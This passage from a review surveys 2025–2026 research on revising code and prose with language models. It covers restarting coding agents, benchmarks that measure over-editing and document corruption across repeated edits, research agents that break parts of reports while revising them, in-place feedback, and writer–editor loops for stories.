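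Yang reports two agents that did start afresh each time, and they fell even further short of the predicted results. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt, so it should have solved 86.7% within five attempts if they were independent, but it solved 49.5%. OpenHands was predicted to solve 79.0% and solved 44.1%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks. The same differences could explain Verdent's result without any contamination, so the sevenfold rise in the error rate that Yang derives from it is not a reliable estimate of the harm done by old failures.

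### Restarting a coding agent partway through

A coding agent may spend tens of thousands of tokens reading files and running tests before finishing an attempt. Restarting it early discards that work. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs on real software issues to estimate the loss. They stopped some runs at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same issue, with one token limit covering both. The table shows the percentage of issues solved with a limit of 75,000 tokens when half of the active runs restarted. The harness is in brackets.

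| Agent | Continue | Restart the least promising half | Restart a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (OpenHands) | 46.2 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5 (SWE-agent) | 28.7 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (OpenHands) | 27.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (OpenHands) | 41.1 | 35.8 | 36.4 |

Across all settings, limits and thresholds, continuing beat both kinds of restart in 216 of 224 comparisons, and it cost less. A statistical model used the issue text and the agent's actions so far to pick the "least promising" runs. It could tell hard issues from easy ones to some extent, but given a successful and a failed run at the same issue, it ranked the successful one higher only half the time. A neural network trained for the purpose did no better. Repeated attempts at the same issue also tended to end the same way, so on the hardest issues the replacement run usually failed too.

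Even an accurate warning of failure doesn't make a restart worthwhile. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, take the case where half of all runs would succeed, and an alarm catches 90% of the failures but also stops 10% of the successes. If a fresh attempt with the remaining budget succeeds with probability p, restarting at every alarm changes the success rate by

0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

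The success rate rises by 35 points if p is 0.8 but falls by five points if p is zero, even though the alarm is equally accurate in both cases.

Their own runs show how much p depends on the model. They replayed a budget of 30 model calls, with a restart after call 16, on seven issues from the mathematics library SymPy. GPT-5.6-luna, which usually finished early, gained 2.3 points, all from one failed attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 42.3 points because many of its successes came after call 16.

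These restarts happened before anyone knew whether the attempt would fail. A user whose answer has already failed a test loses less by starting again, because the current answer is known to be wrong. The relevant comparison is then between the next revision and a fresh attempt.

### What to carry into a new session

A restarted agent can still use work from the stopped run. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small monitor to stop coding agents that seemed likely to fail on SWE-bench Verified. The replacement agent began with an empty conversation and a full new budget. In one version, it could also inspect the stopped agent's edits and choose whether to apply them. With the monitor at its most aggressive setting, Qwen3.6-27B solved 71.8% of the issues with access to the edits, compared with 66.8% when restarting from nothing and 66.6% without restarts.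 The edits helped most when the monitor had stopped a run that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing lost 27.5% of those successes, compared with 8.8% when the edits were available.

The better result used 44% more tokens than a single run, while restarting from nothing used 18% more. Wang, Lyu and colleagues offered the edits through a tool because they had noticed that long written summaries of the stopped run led the new agent back into the old faulty reasoning.

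Keeping the edited files when clearing the conversation doesn't always help. Jain and Vedam tested this on four SymPy issues where GPT-5.6-luna kept producing invalid commands. After three in a row, the harness cleared the conversation, kept the edited files and supplied a short list of the changes. The agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 under the ordinary harness, and the average cost rose by 57%. However, the new agent had to start from those edits, and the model almost never solved these issues.

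In the guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic advises users who have corrected the same problem twice without success to clear the conversation and write a better first prompt that includes what they have learned. It says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but cites no measurements. Clearing the conversation does not undo edits to files, but a separate command can return the files to an earlier state.

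This advice is compatible with Gumaan's finding that a retry from an identical transcript repeats the failure, because a better prompt changes the transcript. Blind resampling relies only on randomness for a different answer, which is enough for a small model on a short exercise. A new prompt with the missing information should do more, since it keeps what the feedback revealed and leaves out the failed code. No study here tests Anthropic's procedure directly, and the threshold of two corrections is a rule of thumb. If the failed tests are still changing from round to round, as o4-mini's were, there is little reason to interrupt.

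After a third failed correction to the function that adds up the numbers from a to b, a user could open a new chat and write that the sum includes b, that the function returns 0 if a is larger than b, and that the inputs 1 and 4 must give 10. For a long report, the user should also paste in the current draft, because Yen and colleagues found that a summary is a poor substitute.

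## How much models change beyond what they were asked to fix

Pasting the current draft into a new conversation gives the model the right text, but the model may still change parts nobody complained about. A rewrite of this kind produced the formula that fixed `sum_between(1, 4)` and broke `sum_between(5, 2)`. Most of the coding experiments described so far count a rewrite as a success if it passes the tests. Two benchmarks from April 2026 measure the changes themselves, one in code and the other in documents from 52 fields.

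### Planting bugs and counting edits

Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, start from working solutions to Python exercises. They choose a type of error and have a language model introduce it by adding, deleting or changing one line. They discard any altered program that still passes its tests. They then combine up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that repairing one should not affect the others. Because they know which lines changed, they know the smallest repair.

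The model under test receives the exercise and the faulty program, with instructions to make minimal edits and not to write a new solution. Chai and colleagues check each bug separately. They take the model's edit for that bug, add the known repairs for all the other bugs, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the model has repaired the bug. This gives two measures:

bug recall = (1/k) Σ Fᵢ

edit precision = (1/|Ê|) Σ Fᵢ|Eᵢ|

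Here k is the number of planted bugs, Fᵢ is 1 if the model repaired bug i and 0 if not, |Eᵢ| is the number of lines in the known repair for bug i, and |Ê| is the number of lines the model edited. Recall is the share of bugs repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repairs required.

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but edits ten lines. Its recall is 2/2 = 1 and its precision is 2/10 = 0.2. A model that edits one line and fixes one bug has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, but the program still fails the tests.

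A correct repair can take more lines than the known one, so the main results allow up to two extra lines per bug if the model's repair needs them. Precision for the ten-line edit would rise from 0.2 to 6/10 = 0.6 if both repairs needed three lines, but would stay at 0.2 if each needed only one.

### Equal pass rates, unequal edits

The main test has 5,751 programs. The table shows five of the nine models, with all figures as percentages.

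| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex were both told to make minimal edits. They passed the tests about equally often, but their precision differed by 32 points. The precision figures are low partly because Chai and colleagues had removed the easiest programs. With those included, precision was 78.1% for Sonnet and 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

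Some of the gap comes from the scoring method. A program that passes all its tests should have no planted bugs left, so average recall should never be lower than the pass rate. It is lower for GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek because, after a large rewrite, the scoring program can't always match the model's edits to the planted bugs, and unmatched edits earn no credit. Better matching would do little to raise the precision of a complete rewrite, though. If only two of 30 changed lines were necessary, precision would still be under 7%.

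Chai and colleagues also inspected 240 imperfect repairs by hand. Some fixed every bug and passed the tests but edited too much. Of these, two thirds changed code that was already correct, 10% added unnecessary safety checks, and 8% were complete rewrites. In about 2%, the supposedly excessive edit fixed a real bug in the original solution. Of the programs that failed their tests, 39% had all the planted bugs fixed but contained a new error. Yen and colleagues saw the same kind of regression among graded requirements.

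A revised version of the study adds newer models and 484 programs with longer bugs, some in files of more than 1,000 lines. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of these programs with a precision of 60.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 passed fewer, 75.8%, but with a higher precision of 77.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Opus's precision and passed 85.1%, so a model does not have to rewrite more to succeed more often.

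Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, found a similar difference between models on 400 short Python functions. One function had an off-by-one error that a one-line change would fix. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to check the input, convert data types and handle missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Twenty models each tried to repair this function five times. Among those that succeeded every time, the median number of lines inserted ranged from 2 to 60, and the newest models did not consistently insert fewer lines.

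### What retries and instructions change

Chai and colleagues also allowed up to three revisions on 500 of the programs. In one setting, the models saw only their failed attempts, while in another they also saw the tests and error messages. More programs passed and recall rose, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. With test feedback, Claude Code had the highest precision, at about 50%.

Chai and colleagues conclude that models often treat a failed test as a reason for another broad rewrite. The results also have a simpler explanation. A failed test shows what the program still does wrong, but not which lines the model changed needlessly. The loop ends once the tests pass, so the model never gets a round to make its edit smaller.

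Models generally change less code when the prompt explicitly asks them to. When Chai and colleagues removed the request for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%. Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a plain repair request. They measured excess as the proportion of the function's tokens that the model changed, minus the proportion that the smallest repair would change. The added words reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points. Excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159 for GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, but hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.7, which already made small edits.

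### Is a larger patch a worse patch?

Both studies use planted bugs that need only tiny repairs, so almost any large edit is excessive. Real software issues may need larger changes. A developer would also welcome some additions, such as a new test that catches the bug if it returns.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, in GitHub's coding agent Copilot CLI. They split each patch (the full set of changes an agent submits) into blocks of neighbouring lines, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They graded the human developers' patches for the same issues the same way.

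On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. But 61% of the edits that weren't needed to pass the benchmark's tests were tests the agent had added or changed itself, and another 13% were documentation. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were necessary, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Three Gemini Flash models left significantly more unneeded code than the developers, and 11 models left significantly less. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, most of the extra edits were code, but the share of code that was necessary was again similar for agents and developers.

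This is a strong objection to judging an edit by its size, but the comparison with developers is weaker than it looks. Tests don't cover everything a developer intends. When Goel and colleagues added checks that gave credit for behaviour matching the developer's patch, the agents fell 4.5 points behind. The method can also miss excess code. Removing an unnecessary helper function breaks the code that calls it, so the helper counts as needed.

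Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for instance by raising an error on inputs not mentioned in the issue. Agents wrote 83% of this code while making the fix, and hardly any of it was left over from debugging. Code they wrote while revising a fix was unneeded slightly more often than code in the first version (29% versus 25%).

Unneeded code is hard to remove afterwards. When agents reviewed their own patches, they found only 36% of it, and about a third of what they marked for removal was needed. A program that undid every block the visible tests didn't require found 67%, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the issue.

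### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses edits that can be reversed, because writing a correct answer for every possible edit would take a lot of expert work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real files from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each set comes with five to ten pairs of instructions.

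In one pair of instructions, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end with the original ledger. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions. Each interaction is a new conversation that contains the current files, one instruction and some related documents the model doesn't need.

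After each round trip, a program compares the document with the original:

score after k interactions = sim(s, ŝ)

Here s is the original, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity score from 0 to 1, calculated by different rules for each field. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40%, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. If 90% of the ingredients, all of the steps and half of the tips are preserved, the score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does.

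The table shows average scores as percentages for six of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which the score fell by at least ten points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2 |
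| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4 |

The three best models lost an average of 25% by the end, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. The average is misleading about a typical run because a few severe errors caused 81 to 86% of the losses in the three best models. These models returned the document almost intact in many round trips, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one.

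This makes spot checks unreliable. Only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had a severe error in the first round trip, so a user who checked only the first edits would usually have found little wrong. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two interactions but were almost 16 points apart after 20.

The kind of damage also differed between models. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user may notice because the document shrinks. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

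### Document size, session length and tools

Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on documents of different lengths in five fields. After 20 interactions, the model scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Its score also dropped in longer sessions, falling to 58.7% over 100 interactions, although the losses slowed in the second half. Leaving out documents the task didn't need raised its score after 20 interactions from 71.5% to 77.8%.

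The variety of the edits mattered more than their number. In a smaller test with one set of files per field, GPT-5.4 ended at about 87% when it repeated the same round trip ten times and at 67% when the tasks varied.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with it, by an average of six points, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The tools should have let the models change a few lines without touching the rest of a file, but the models still often wrote out whole files instead of using code to edit them. Using tools also greatly increased the amount of text they had to process.

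Every interaction began in a new conversation, so the losses can't have come from old attempts in the transcript. The errors accumulated in the document, so starting a new chat does not protect it if the user pastes in a damaged draft.

### What the round trips measure

DELEGATE-52 is a less direct measure of unrequested change than edit precision. Splitting a ledger by expense or converting its currency affects most of the document, so many of the errors may be mistakes in the requested work rather than changes to parts the model should have left alone. The score also doesn't distinguish errors in the edit from errors in its reversal. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a model can score well by doing only part of an edit, because a partial edit is easier to reverse. An automated check classed 16.7% of the steps as partly done, so the scores may be slightly too high.

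However, the average of 25% can sound worse than it is. It gives weaving patterns the same weight as Python, where 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly. Each field's scoring rules also determine how many points are deducted for an error, so a loss of 25 points doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

Nobody checked the document between edits, which is unusual for important work. In May 2026, after the study drew wide attention, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of how useful the models are. It reported losses of 19 to 34% for strong models, but less than 1% on average for Python. It also lists a limitation: the simple harness does not represent commercial products, which can check their own work and use tools made for specific file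 types. That caveat is reasonable, but the note gives no measurements of how much those safeguards help.

### Later models and office files

Tests of later models use different tasks, so their results can't show how far scores on DELEGATE-52 have risen. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) gave three office agents 170 tasks with spreadsheets, presentations and documents, and checked both the requested change and everything that should have stayed the same. On the 50 easy tasks, OpenAI's Codex, running the model gpt-6-sol, made every requested change correctly, but a hidden worksheet called "Lists" became visible in eight of the spreadsheets. The fault was the same each time, so it probably had a single technical cause, such as the way the agent saved the file.

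None of the three agents fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks, in which one request affected a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. Unrequested changes were not the main reason, since Codex averaged 80 out of 100 for preserving content but only 44 for making the required changes. The scoring is also strict. Wu and Wu note that it may reject acceptable wording, and no independent reviewers judged the files.

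Claude Opus 5's errors in single edits to Microsoft Word documents also came mostly from the requested change itself, such as a footnote with the wrong numbering format. Of the 59 incorrect documents it produced in *WordEval* (2026), only five were wrong mainly because it had changed something outside the request.

Repeated edits still do damage. In *AVCodeEdit* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and two smaller models edited audio and video by writing code, with a new goal in each of three rounds. By the third round, the results passed only 88 to 92% of the checks on the source material that they had passed at first. The experiment covered just 50 tasks. Its rounds also took place within one session, so old attempts in the transcript may have contributed to the decline.

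### When a rewrite matters

Regenerating a short script that renames holiday photos is usually harmless, because the user can run it on copies of a few files and nobody will maintain it. Good tests make rewriting safer in general. Chai and colleagues took 216 repairs that had passed their tests but differed from the original solution, and ran them against LeetCode's larger, hidden set of tests. Of these, 212 passed. Sometimes a rewrite is the right repair, as when a program is too slow and needs a different algorithm.

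Code reviewers spend time checking every changed line, including the unnecessary ones. Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs and asked which repair in each pair was easier to review. In 95% of the pairs with a clear preference, the majority chose the one with less excess editing. A rewrite can also remove a special case that someone added years ago for a reason the tests don't cover.

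The risk is greater in a contract, where a missing condition can change what someone owes and no test will catch it. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, the agent WorkBuddy had to change a deadline to 30 days after acceptance. It entered the new deadline correctly but dropped the condition that a compliant invoice must come first. A reader who checked only the deadline would have approved the document, but comparing it word by word with the old version would have revealed the omission.

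## Revising reports and stories from a reader's comments

Prose has no equivalent of a software test, so a person or a model has to compare the old and new versions and judge which is better. In most experiments, another language model does this.

### Who decides whether a text has improved

People often disagree about whether a story needs revising, even when it is short. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) asked groups of three people whether they agreed with a model that had called a very short story perfect. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance, was 0.15 for this question and 0.40 for whether a suggested change would improve the story.

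Specialists also disagree about which draft is best. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) asked finance professionals to choose the best of three model-written briefs answering the same question about a company. About ten people judged each set, and a single brief won more than 60% of the votes for only 25 of 101 questions.

A model judge is cheaper, but it may be biased. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score science fiction stories for qualities such as depth of character. Its scores correlated fairly well with the average rating of nine students (0.61 to 0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But it gave its highest scores to stories written by GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suspect it is biased towards its own writing, although GPT-4o was also the most capable writer in the comparison.

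A rubric makes judging easier by replacing "is this better?" with narrower questions, but a report can cover every point in the rubric and still be tedious to read.

### Research agents that break what they have written

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, on 266 research questions. Experts had written a rubric for each question, listing an average of 13 to 26 points to cover, depending on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether a report covered each point fully, partly or not at all, and the report's coverage score was the weighted average of these judgments.

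Each agent then revised its report once after one of three kinds of feedback:

- a content comment, which a model wrote in the style of a user, about one point the report had missed
- a format comment, for instance a request for bullet points or a short summary
- a bare instruction to reflect on the report and revise it

The agents met most of the requests, but they also weakened or removed points that nobody had criticised. The break rate is Chen and colleagues' term for the share of previously covered points that lost some or all of their coverage. The table gives all figures as percentages.

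| Agent | Content requests met | Break rate, content comment | Break rate, format comment | Break rate, "reflect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

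An agent can do what the user asks and still make the report worse. Suppose a rubric has 20 equal points and the first report fully covers 12, or 60%. The revision adds the point the user asked for, but four of the original 12 drop from full to partial coverage, worth half a point each. The new total is 12 + 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 11 points, or 55%. In the experiment, coverage fell after a content comment on all three benchmarks for every agent except DR Tulu, which improved slightly on two. Coverage also fell for all five agents after format comments, which should not have affected the content.

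Citations also got worse in another check, which compared each cited claim with the web page it cited. After one content comment, the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for OpenAI's agent and by 4 to 6 points for DR Tulu. Perplexity's agent did worst when it was told only to reflect, and 68% of its revised reports contained no citations.

Further comments didn't repair the damage. On a subset of 75 questions, the agents wrote four versions, receiving one new content comment after each version before the last. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' coverage with that of an ideal agent that met every request and broke nothing. By the fourth version, the gap ranged from 9 points for OpenAI's agent to 26 for Perplexity's. Fixes from earlier rounds also disappeared. Perplexity's agent met about 90% of the requests when it first received them,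 but its fourth version met only 66% of all the requests it had received, even though the earlier comments were still in the transcript.

Comments that combined several requests worked better than comments with a single request. Coverage rose more, as expected, but the break rate also fell. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that an agent given a single request may reorganise the whole report around it.

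The scoring seems sound for the points that the judge marked as broken. Two of the researchers checked 60 of those decisions and agreed with at least 95% of them. They sampled only those points, so the check doesn't measure how many losses the judge missed. The score also counts every lost point as damage, even if a reader would have preferred the shorter report.

These agents are from 2025, and most ran on small models. In a test of ten questions with OpenAI's larger o3 agent, the break rate after a content comment was still 19.1%. Ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison, and no later agents were tested.

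### Turning a comment into an edit plan

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on two of the agents. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's comment into a list of specific local edits, followed by an instruction to make only those changes. In the second, a separate reviser, rather than the agent, revised the report. It used Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model that follows instructions well, and a search tool. The table shows the results after one content comment, with changes in percentage points from the first draft.

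| Agent and method | Break rate (%) | Change in coverage | Change in supported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ordinary comment | 29.6 | −3.7 | −22.2 |
| OpenAI, edit plan | 16.1 | +2.2 | −26.3 |
| OpenAI, separate reviser | 10.7 | +5.1 | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu, ordinary comment | 25.6 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu, edit plan | 14.1 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu, separate reviser | 9.5 | +5.8 | −8.4 |

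The edit plan nearly halved the break rate, and the reviser reduced it even more. Training a research agent to search and reason over many steps may not help it change one paragraph and leave the next alone. Both remedies helped much less with format comments, possibly because a request to restructure a report affects most of it anyway.

Neither remedy solved the citation problem, and both made it worse for OpenAI's agent. A user who asks for an edit plan therefore still has to recheck the sources after every revision.

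Even with an edit plan, the agent had to write out the entire report again, so every sentence and link could change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*APRES*, 2026) avoided this in a system that revises scientific papers. Their model writes each edit as a passage to find and its replacement, and a program makes the substitution. They chose this method because the model tended to shorten papers drastically when it wrote them out in full. They also blocked edits to tables to protect the experimental results. A user can do something similar by asking for only the replacement passages and pasting them in by hand.

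### Correcting the text directly

A user who knows what is wrong can correct it directly. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the user edit the model's answer, delete whatever follows from the mistake, and have the model continue from there. Suppose the draft that says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 goes on to describe Paris at the turn of the century. The user changes the year to 1889 and deletes the description, and the model writes a new one. The wrong year is no longer in the transcript, so the model can't copy it.

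Choi and colleagues designed the method to prevent three failures of ordinary feedback: regressions, repeated mistakes, and corrections that lead to new errors later in the text.

They measured the effect on problems with definite answers, using five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini played the user and commented on the first serious error without revealing the answer. For in-place feedback, it also edited the model's answer. In a third condition, GPT-5 mini edited the answer in the same way, but the model received the edited text as a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in the transcript. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the last turn. The GPQA questions were given without their answer options.

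| Test and model | First answer | Ordinary comments | Edited answer sent as a message | In-place feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |

On GPQA, the edit itself produced most of the improvement over ordinary comments, and removing the old conversation added less. On the mathematics problems, Qwen gained nothing from the edit alone but gained seven points from continuing in a clean transcript.

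Some of the improvement came from GPT-5 mini, a stronger model that wrote corrections into the smaller models' solutions. When the feedback identified the error but not how to fix it, in-place feedback still did better on GPQA, but by only four to seven points instead of 23 to 26. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 41% of GPT-5 mini's edits to Gemma's mathematics solutions to be appropriate, and a careful person might edit better.

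Choi and colleagues used grid-filling logic puzzles to see which failures the method prevented. Under ordinary feedback, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one turn to the next. But as the conversation grew, they corrected a smaller share of the wrong cells, both those the feedback named and those it didn't. Eventually they corrected fewer than one in ten of the unmentioned ones. With in-place feedback, the models corrected a larger share of both kinds in later turns.

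The research agents had the opposite problem. They met nearly every request but damaged the rest of the report. A grid is short and easy to copy exactly, but a model rewriting a report of several thousand words has many more chances to leave something out.

### What people thought of the two methods

Choi and colleagues then tested the method on writing. They recruited 15 people who had each written at least one research paper in English. Gemma 3 27B summarised part of a paper that each participant knew well, and the participant improved the summary in three ways: by sending comments, by editing in place, and by choosing between the two for each correction. The order of the three varied. After each one, participants rated their experience from 1 to 10 on five questions.

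Editing in place scored higher than sending comments on all five measures, with the largest difference for fatigue. Participants found it tiring to wait for a full new draft each time and to see corrected mistakes return. They also complained that the model changed parts they hadn't mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted. They had to reread the whole summary after every comment.

Comments still helped when participants knew what direction they wanted but not the wording, or when they wanted to change how the whole text flowed. Editing in place gave little help to participants who didn't know how to fix a passage, and it was tedious when there were many small things to remove.

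Letting participants choose freely between the methods received the highest ratings on every question. Participants said it was most efficient to restructure the summary with comments first and then polish the details in place. A few found deciding which method to use a small burden.

This result is plausible but not very surprising, since people who could use either method had the advantages of both. The people who did the editing also gave the ratings, and they knew which method they were using. No outside reader compared the finished summaries, so the study shows which method people liked but doesn't establish which one produced the best text.

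Most commercial providers don't let users edit part of an answer and have the model continue from there. The nearest substitute in an ordinary chat is to correct the draft by hand, paste it into a new conversation and ask the model to rewrite only the text after the correction.

### Stories with a writer and an editor

In fiction, even an expert may not be able to identify the right correction. *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (Valdivia and Burelli, 2026) describes a board game in which children aged three to six choose tiles for a story, such as a cat, a kitchen and a black dress. One model writes the story, and another scores it and explains the score. The first model then revises the story, and the cycle repeats.

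Gemma 2 2B wrote stories for about 1,000 combinations of tiles, and five models edited them. The table shows each editor's average score out of 100 for each version.

| Editor | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 82 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 79 | 82 | 83 | 85 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 79 | 85 | 87 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75 | 81 | 84 | 85 | 86 |

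Every editor's largest gain came after the first critique. For some editors, the scores also varied more in later rounds. After looking at examples, Valdivia and Burelli suggest that revising a story that already has a very high score can make it worse.

The rise in scores is weak evidence that the stories improved. The editor awarded points for whether the story clearly included the chosen character, place, mood, object and activity, plus a surprise guest. The writer saw the critique, so it could raise its score by making these elements more obvious. From the second round on, the editor also saw the earlier story and its own evaluation of it, and was asked whether the new story was an improvement, which could have biased it toward a higher score. Two professional writers and a designer of the game looked at some of the results and thought the stories had become more coherent, but Valdivia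 and Burelli describe this review as preliminary.

Li and colleagues used three writers instead of one, aiming to keep their stories different. Each writer was a model with a persona, such as an ecological or a futuristic writer, and wrote a science fiction story of about 300 words. The writers reviewed one another's drafts and revised their own, but did not see the others' revisions. In a rival method, LLM Discussion, the writers kept reading one another's current drafts.

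When Llama 3.2 3B wrote the stories, GPT-4o gave those written in a single attempt an average of 3.4 to 3.6 out of 5 on the five qualities it judged. Stories revised through discussion averaged 3.7 to 3.9, and those revised through blind review averaged 4.0. Most scores peaked after three rounds, and all fell after the fourth. Blind review used about nine times as much computation as writing a single story, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with choosing the best of nine independent stories.

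The experiment doesn't really test whether hiding revisions preserves variety. Li and colleagues measured how far the stories differed from 1,003 classic science fiction books, not how far the three writers' stories differed from one another. Three nearly identical stories could all score well if no older book resembled them. Even on this measure, blind review scored only slightly higher than discussion (0.441 against 0.435, where higher means less similar to the old books). The nine students rated only stories from blind review, so we can't tell from their ratings whether it was better than the other methods.

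### How good a model's criticism is

These loops depend on an editor that can find what is wrong with a story. To test whether models can do this, Rashkin and colleagues made three damaged copies of each of 326 short stories. They translated one copy into German and back ten times, swapped two neighbouring sentences in another and deleted a sentence from the third. Eight models from the Bloomz, Gemma, Gemini and GPT families commented on the originals and the damaged copies. People rated 1,920 of the comments on scales from 0 to 1.

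GPT-4 did best overall. Its suggestions averaged 0.83 for whether they would improve the story, 0.76 for whether they would fix the biggest problem, and 0.59 for whether they would repair the planted damage. The suggestions were usually specific to the story and often reasonable, but they missed the main fault fairly often. The models had more trouble spotting missing and misplaced sentences than the awkward wording left by translation.

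Praise was less reliable than criticism. When GPT-4 called a story perfect, the raters' average agreement was only 0.57. Models also commented more often than people did on style and on adding or removing information. People more often pointed out problems with spelling, grammar and coherence, or said there was nothing to fix.

The way users ask for criticism affects how well the model identifies a text's biggest fault. The worst prompt, which challenged the model to find the one problem in the text, scored 0.44 on this measure. A request for a bulleted list, with categories such as fluency and coherence to consider, scored 0.72. However, a longer list is more likely to include the main problem, and the writer still has to recognise which item it is.

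Newer models have since replaced all eight, and the stories were only a few sentences long. The study also included only one round of criticism, so it can't show whether an editor's advice stays useful as a draft improves.

### Readers who compared drafts

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that many rounds of revision can improve a text in human readers' judgment. Their system first searched for a rubric that predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper. Then, for up to 120 rounds, a model used scores on this rubric to revise papers submitted to two leading machine learning conferences. Each revision generally started from the best-scoring version so far, not the latest.

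Researchers and engineers who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs compared 364 original papers with their revisions, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair. A majority preferred the revision in 287 cases (79%), and all three preferred the original in only 12. About 74% of individual votes went to the revision.

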